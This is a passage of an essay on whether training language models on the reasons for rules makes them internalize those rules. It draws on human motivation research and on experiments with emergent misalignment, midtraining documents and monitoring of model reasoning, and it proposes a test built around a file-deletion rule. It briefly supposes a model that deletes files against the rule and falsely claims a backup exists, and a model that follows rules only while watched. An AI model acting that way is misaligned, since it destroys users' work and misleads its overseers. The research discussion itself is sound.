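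Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

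## The argument from people to models, premise by premise

The training experiments haven't isolated what a reason adds to a rule, so the case for explaining rules to models still leans on an analogy with people. The analogy has four steps:

1. When someone explains a rule to people in a supportive way, they tend to internalize it.
2. People who have internalized a rule follow it when nobody is watching, and in situations its author didn't foresee.
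3. Training a model on the reasons for a rule is like giving a person those reasons, in the respects that matter.
4. So training a model on the reasons makes it hold the rule, where training on the rule alone might produce mere compliance.

### Who argues something like this

These steps are a reconstruction and shouldn't all be attributed to any one source. Anthropic accepts something like the conclusion, but when it announced Claude's constitution, it argued from the need to handle new situations and didn't mention self-determination theory. Kutasov and colleagues argue from test results, though one of their assumptions comes close to the third step. They wrote stories about AI characters in good mental health because they think a model's knowledge of characters draws heavily on human psychology. They expected the assistant to carry these characters' habits into new situations, much as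 a healthy person would.

Other writers draw on different parts of human psychology. *You can't tell a conscience from a leash by watching*, a forum post, uses the psychiatrist Murray Bowen's idea of differentiation of self, the ability to keep a value as one's own under pressure from other people. According to *Moral Education of AI*, rules that a mind doesn't own fail in practice, and values last when they have been modelled, practised and reinforced. That gives more weight to example than to explanation. *Value Internalization* (2024) presents a model of how children might internalize their caregivers' feedback, and compares caregivers to the people who rate a language model's answers. The comparison is based on approval and doesn't involve giving reasons.

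In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) cite Ryan and Deci and test whether appeals to purpose, money or guilt affect models. But they put these appeals in prompts and did no training, so they didn't study internalization.

The doubts are just as partial. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks people follow norms because of innate social rewards, which future AI systems may lack. OpenAI researchers found little benefit from training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs, but they remain hopeful about related methods.

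### The evidence about people

The first step is true only with qualifications. In most of the experiments where people internalized a task, they got sympathy and freedom from pressure along with the reason. A reason by itself made tasks seem more valuable, but on average it didn't make people's motivation more autonomous.

The second step has weaker support. The evidence on what people do unsupervised comes mainly from laboratory observations lasting a few minutes and from correlations. Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe studies by Burton and others in which students with more identified motivation performed better, even after controlling for how well the students expected to do. They also cite a study in which people with introjected motivation who were in treatment for drug and alcohol problems had arguments both for and against changing. This suggests that people who pressure themselves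 to follow a rule also keep in mind reasons to break it.

None of this tests whether people who have internalized a rule apply it well in situations its author never considered, which is what developers most want to know. It seems likely that they do, because they usually know the rule's purpose. But people can know a rule's purpose without having internalized it, so success in new situations may come from understanding alone.

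Even if models responded exactly as people do, then, the argument would support only a modest and rather unreliable benefit.

### What happens to a reason in training

According to self-determination theory, reasons work by helping to satisfy needs. Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) call the theory "a truly human science" because it considers both people's capacity for awareness and self-regulation and their vulnerability to defensiveness and control. Nothing in a model's training obviously corresponds to a need for autonomy. A different mechanism could still produce the same result in a model, but the human experiments would not be much evidence for that result, because they concern a mechanism the model lacks. The evidence would have to come from models.

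A reason also works on a person by connecting a rule to something she already values. Whether a model has anything similar depends on when the developer introduces the reason. A model that has only learned to predict web text has no settled concern for a reason about protecting people to connect with. A finished assistant has fairly stable tendencies, and a new rule might connect with those. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their documents before most of the assistant training, so training on them had to instill the concern as well as the rule. A developer could test how much the timing matters by training one model on the documents before assistant training and another on the same documents afterward.

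The largest difference is that people can reject a reason. A teenager who finds his parents' explanation insulting may break the rule on purpose. A model has no comparable chance to reject the reason during training, which makes the training text more probable whether its argument is good or bad.

A model may adopt a behaviour without being given a reason for it. In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and others trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had never been trained on an example of this. If a description without reasons can produce a behaviour, it is hard to know how much the reasons contribute when a description that includes them produces one too.

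The contrast with people is less sharp for small children. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that norms spread partly through them. A toddler doesn't weigh the arguments for most of the rules she picks up. But this similarity doesn't help the argument much, because the experiments on giving reasons involved people who can consider an explanation and find it unconvincing.

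Developers often train a model to write reasons as well as read them. This seems closer to the studies in which students worked out for themselves why a lesson mattered. With Anthropic's advice dataset, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 trained on answers it had written itself, but it had to make them fit the constitution, whereas those students could choose reasons they cared about. It was more like a student who drafts an essay on honesty and revises it until it agrees with her teacher's notes. She may come to believe what she wrote, but her teacher can't tell from the essay whether she does.

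Acknowledging feelings has no clear counterpart in training models. The closest is probably admitting a rule's drawbacks, for example by telling the model that asking first will sometimes make it miss a deadline. Models do produce complaints that someone could acknowledge. When Nahum and colleagues asked a model how motivated it was to count from 1 to 1 billion, it gave a low rating and mentioned that the task was repetitive and time-consuming. Sympathy might affect what such a model does next, because it has learned from text how people respond to sympathy, but nobody knows whether the complaint reflects a feeling that sympathy could relieve.

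### Patterns learned from human text

The usual reply to these objections is that models learn human patterns from human writing, so they may respond to reasons as people do, even without needs or anything like a childhood. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the most developed version of this reply in *The Persona Selection Model*. They think a model learns to simulate many characters during its original training, and later training refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

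Their best evidence comes from experiments on computer code. Models trained to write code with security flaws in response to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing flawed code for someone who wants it suggests obedience, while slipping it into an ordinary job suggests malice.

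This supports the analogy better than anything else on the model side, because the model's outputs stayed the same and only the context changed. A reason could work similarly. One training example might show an assistant declining to delete a file because a colleague may still need it, and another might show it declining because the policy forbids it. The first suggests a considerate character and the second an obedient one. Still, in this account the reason matters as a sign of character, and the model need not find it convincing.

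Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* makes the related argument that a system that learns language on a large scale also learns how justifications and excuses work. A justification offers reasons that another person can accept or reject, while an excuse admits a standard and asks for an exception. The argument is plausible, but people use the same knowledge to make bad excuses. Human writing also has many characters who obey only while somebody is watching, and a model that has learned human patterns has learned that one too.

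Nahum and colleagues' experiments suggest that models match human patterns more closely in their self-reports than in their behavior. They gave five models, all now several generations old, more than 1,300 tasks, and put one of ten short statements, or none, before each task. Some statements gave the work a purpose, and others offered $1,000, threatened punishment or appealed to guilt. All of these raised the models' ratings of their own motivation, but their effects on effort and quality varied from model to model. Only statements that called the work futile or meaningless reliably changed it, and they made it worse.

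Purpose and guilt both raised the models' ratings, which is a problem for the analogy because self-determination theory depends on the difference between them. The ratings also correlated 0.47 with how motivated people thought a typical human would be. Models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which people thought would appeal to humans but not to AI systems. A model trained on a lot of text about volunteering could report this motivation without any tendency to act on it.

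OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is a more direct test because it involved training. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well when they had a chance to misbehave, another on the same number of documents about AIs that misbehaved in such situations, and the third on neither set. Both sets discussed why the AI had avoided the alternative. All three versions then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

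On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on documents about good behaviour first. On most of the chat tests, however, the two versions trained on documents did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version without documents. When the models worked as agents, the average scores of the three didn't differ significantly. We wouldn't normally expect a human student who had read thousands of accounts of why an AI chose to deceive someone to turn out as honest as one who had read the opposite. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents may simply have made AI alignment more prominent to the model.

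This result limits the argument but doesn't refute it. OpenAI used fictional scenarios, while Anthropic used documents describing a particular character and its values, and combined them with training in good conduct. On OpenAI's blackmail test, though, the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs did better than the version trained on text about misbehaving AIs, which fits Anthropic's findings.

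One can also reply that a developer doesn't need models to resemble people inside. The company whose files a model handles needs it only to act in every situation as someone who held the rule would. I think that is all the company needs, but it changes the conclusion. "Holding" a rule now means following it reliably, which doesn't support saying that the model endorses it.

### Where the wish to follow norms comes from

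Byrnes's view challenges the idea that explanations supply motivation at all. On this view, the human brain has an innate reward for approval. We feel good when someone we admire is pleased with us, and also when we merely imagine that they would be. This is why most people take pride in following a norm when they are alone. When a parent explains a rule, the child already wants to be someone the parent would admire.

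Reinforcement learning doesn't give an AI system this kind of reward unless its programmers build it in. If they secretly reward a robot whenever they notice it following a rule, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following the rule, which is different from wanting to follow it. Language models are a special case because they learn so much by imitating people, and Byrnes grants that they show some of the same behaviour. He takes no side on whether it would last in more powerful models. On this view, explaining rules to Claude could still work, but an explanation can only direct a motive the model has from some other source.

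Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much of this is innate. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a widely held account in which people have a dedicated mental system for learning their community's rules, following them and punishing people who break them. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes that people inherit such a system genetically and offers an explanation based on cultural evolution. If people acquire their norm psychology from their culture, a model trained on that culture's writing might acquire part of it too.

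But Heyes argues against machinery specialized for rules, and a general pleasure in approval isn't specialized in that way. Byrnes could accept most of Heyes's account and still hold that the learning depends on an innate reward. A child learns her culture among people who praise and scold her, which is rather different from reading about praise and scolding.

Byrnes's account is also in some tension with self-determination theory. Someone who follows a rule because she imagines her friends admiring her for it seems to be acting from introjection. If imagined approval motivates most human norm-following, some of what psychologists classify as identification may be a pleasant form of introjection. Deci and Ryan would have to show that endorsing a value involves more than imagined approval.

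Whether the argument applies to language models depends a lot on how much of their training is still imitation. *The persona selection model* (Marks and colleagues, LessWrong version) lists as an open question whether models stay as character-like when developers use more reinforcement learning. If they don't, any human-like response to reasons could weaken too.

### Two things a reason can do

A reason can make someone want to follow a rule, or it can just tell them what the rule covers. The argument from people to models is about motivation, but much of the practical benefit of explaining a rule could come from clarifying what it covers.

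Curren and Ryan (2020) draw a similar distinction in *Moral self-determination*. They think moral motivation requires both responsiveness to moral reasons and valuing the people whose interests are at stake. In an example they discuss from the philosopher Michael Stocker, you are recovering in hospital and a friend, Smith, keeps visiting. You gradually realize that Smith comes out of duty and not because of you. Smith acts on the right reasons but without valuing you. A person can also fail in the opposite way, by caring a great deal about someone but misjudging what would help.

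A person can understand a rule's purpose fully and still have no wish to serve it. A tax adviser who knows exactly why a law exists can say how it applies to a case the law doesn't mention, but she can also use that knowledge to find a way around the law.

When a model handles a new situation well after training on the reasons for a rule, this isn't yet evidence that it has internalized the rule. The training may only have made it better at predicting what its developers would count as a violation. That improvement would still be a good reason to explain rules to models, and it doesn't depend on the analogy with people.

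To separate the two effects, a researcher can look at cases that the rule's wording plainly covers but in which obeying means giving something up. The wording already makes clear that the rule applies, so if the reason still improves the model's conduct, it must have an effect beyond showing what the rule covers.

### Never delete shared files without asking

Suppose a company uses a model to tidy its shared drive. The rule is "never delete shared files without asking", and the reason is that lost work can't be recovered.

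The reason helps when the model is about to save a new budget over an old one with the same name. The rule as worded covers only deletion, but overwriting destroys the old budget just as thoroughly. A model given the reason can infer that it should check with the user first, and that moving a file to another folder doesn't carry this risk because nothing is lost.

Then the model finds a folder of old drafts and a note that the company backs up the drive every night. The rule still requires the model to ask before deleting the drafts. But if the only objection to deleting files is that nobody can recover them, the apparent backup seems to remove that objection. The same reason that extended the rule to overwriting now supports an exception to it.

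The exception for backed-up files is riskier than it looks. The last backup may have failed, or it may have run before this morning's edits. Suppose 2% of the files that seem to have a backup don't have one. An employee who deletes ten such files a month will lose about one every five months, while a model that deletes a thousand a month will lose about twenty every month.

A better explanation would be that lost work can't be recovered and the model often can't tell whether a copy exists. With the added clause, the explanation covers why the model should ask someone, not only why deletion can be bad.

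| Action | Rule alone | With "lost work can't be recovered" | With the added clause about copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a colleague's only draft | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Saving over an old budget | Not covered | Ask | Ask |
| Moving a file to another folder | Not covered | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Deleting drafts that seem to have a backup | Ask | Perhaps go ahead | Ask |
| Deleting a duplicate the model made a minute ago | Ask | Go ahead | Go ahead |

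A model could argue with the longer explanation too, by replying that it has checked the backup and can tell in this case. The company may also have reasons that neither version mentions, such as that it has a legal duty to keep records or that the files belong to other people. Any short explanation leaves something out, and a model that treats it as the whole purpose of the rule will make exceptions the rule's author would have rejected. So a developer may want to say explicitly that the rule holds even where the stated reason doesn't seem to apply.

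The table shows only what the rule covers, not what the model will do when the drive is full, the job is due in ten minutes and the person to ask is at lunch. A model could know that it ought to ask, delete the drafts anyway and claim that a backup exists, using the reason for the rule as an excuse for breaking it.

### What carries over from the research on people

The human findings are a good source of hypotheses. In people, a specific reason worked better than a vague one, and adding a weaker reason to a good one made the good one less effective. These findings may not hold for models, but both are easy to test, and a developer who writes long lists of reasons might not think to test the second.

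Researchers can also borrow the experimental designs. According to *You can't tell a conscience from a leash by watching*, Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved less on several tests, but Anthropic couldn't say whether the reminder or the pause was responsible. The photocopier experiment addressed the same problem by including an empty reason. Here, a tool that returned an unrelated paragraph of the same length would show how much the pause contributed.

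The research on people also supports some distrust of reasons that a model recites. Curren and Ryan discuss the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who argues that thoughts about duty are neither necessary nor sufficient for an act to be morally motivated, because moral motivation depends on the person's whole character. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) applies a similar standard to models, which it proposes training on an invented worldview called Simulation Theology. It treats a trained model's mentions of the worldview only as evidence that the training conveyed it, since a model can learn the vocabulary without adopting the aims.

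This distrust shouldn't be total. In one experiment, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained a model to explain its answers to one set of questions and to behave in a new way on a second set, without giving it any explanations for the second set. The model's explanations matched its new behaviour 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time on similar questions it hadn't been trained on. A version without the new behaviour could explain this model's answers only at chance level, so the model's explanations had changed along with its behaviour. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask a model what it does, but it doesn't show that the model behaves that way for the reasons it gives.

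The sizes of the human effects don't carry over to models, and a *d* from one can't be compared with a *d* from the other. In the human studies, *d* is relative to the spread among people, who differ in their upbringing, goals and mood. Copies of a model that go through the same training may differ very little. Suppose that training on reasons cuts a model's misconduct from 20% to 13%. Then *d* is 7 if repeated training runs typically differ by 1 percentage point, and 0.7 if they differ by 10.

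The findings also don't justify saying that a model endorses a rule. Researchers can barely distinguish integration from identification with questionnaires even in people, who have needs and values that a rule can fit with. A model's behavior can show at most that it follows the rule in many situations, including ones where doing so has drawbacks.

### An experiment that could separate the views

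The 1994 dot experiment crossed three supports to make eight introductions. A similar design would work for training a model on the rule about shared files. The researchers would vary three features of the training documents:

- whether they give the reason that lost work can't be recovered
- whether they list cases that count, such as overwriting a file, and say that an apparent backup is no exception
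- whether they put the rule in pressuring words, or calmly and with an admission that asking takes time

This also makes eight versions. Where a version lacks the reason or the list, neutral text about file storage would keep it the same length as the others. Every version would include the same example conversations in which the assistant asks before deleting something, since Kutasov and colleagues found that principles and examples worked best together.

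A reason can show the model what a rule covers and also explain why. The list of cases is meant to separate these two functions by doing only the first. If a reason works only by showing what the rule covers, it should add little in cases that the list already settles.

*A testable framework for AI alignment* suggests what to measure. Its definition of internalization requires five properties, which the researchers could adapt as follows:

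- Observation invariance: the model asks just as often when the session log says that nobody is recording.
- Generalization: it asks in cases that appear in no document, such as putting a password on a file that locks everyone else out.
- Coherence between belief and action: versions that more firmly accept that copies can be missing also ask more often.
- Robustness: the model still asks after further training that rewards it for finishing quickly.
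- Representation: its internal activity differs from that of a model trained only to talk about the rule.

The most informative test would be a plain deletion under a tight deadline. The views make different predictions about it.

| View | Plain deletion under a deadline | Unlisted case, such as the password | Pressuring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models respond to reasons as people do | The reason helps | The reason helps | They weaken the effect of the reason |
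| A reason only shows what a rule covers | The reason makes no difference | The reason helps | They make no difference |
| A reason is a sign of character | The reason helps if it shows concern for colleagues | The reason helps for the same purpose | They do harm if they suggest a resentful or servile character |
| Any text on the subject has the same effect | All eight versions improve equally | All eight versions improve equally | They make no difference |

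If a reason only shows what a rule covers, versions with the reason but no list should also delete more files that seem to have a backup. On a view like Byrnes's, a model's good conduct under the rule depends on a motive it acquired by imitating people. If so, the advantage of a reason should shrink when later training rewards speed, unless that training also rewards asking.

Two rows of the table, the human pattern and the sign of character, lead to similar predictions, so the researchers would need extra versions to tell them apart. One could train the model on stories about a considerate assistant that never explains itself. If that works as well as giving the reason, the character is probably responsible. Another could give a bad reason, such as that deleting files wastes electricity. People can reject a bad reason, and if the model's behaviour improves as much with the bad reason as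 with the good one, the model isn't weighing reasons in any useful sense. A third version, suggested by OpenAI's experiment, could use documents that describe an assistant that deletes files without asking and explain why it does so. A fourth could have the model write its own reasons, with nobody rewriting them.

The researchers would have to repeat the training for each version, because a single run may come out well or badly by luck. Testing one trained model on a thousand files wouldn't show how much runs vary, just as questioning more girls in the same workshop group wouldn't have shown how much the groups differed. Five runs of each of the eight main versions would give forty runs, and the researchers would estimate the effect of the reason by comparing the twenty runs that had it with the twenty that didn't. If runs of the same version typically differ by 4 percentage points in how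 often the model deletes without asking, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 3.7 points.

A small open model would make forty runs affordable, though Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their own methods work at different model sizes. The prediction most typical of self-determination theory, that pressuring words weaken the effect of the reason, is also the most expensive to test. It requires comparing two differences, each based on only twenty runs, and the gap between them would have to be about 7.3 points to be detected. Detecting a gap of 3.7 points would take roughly 160 runs.
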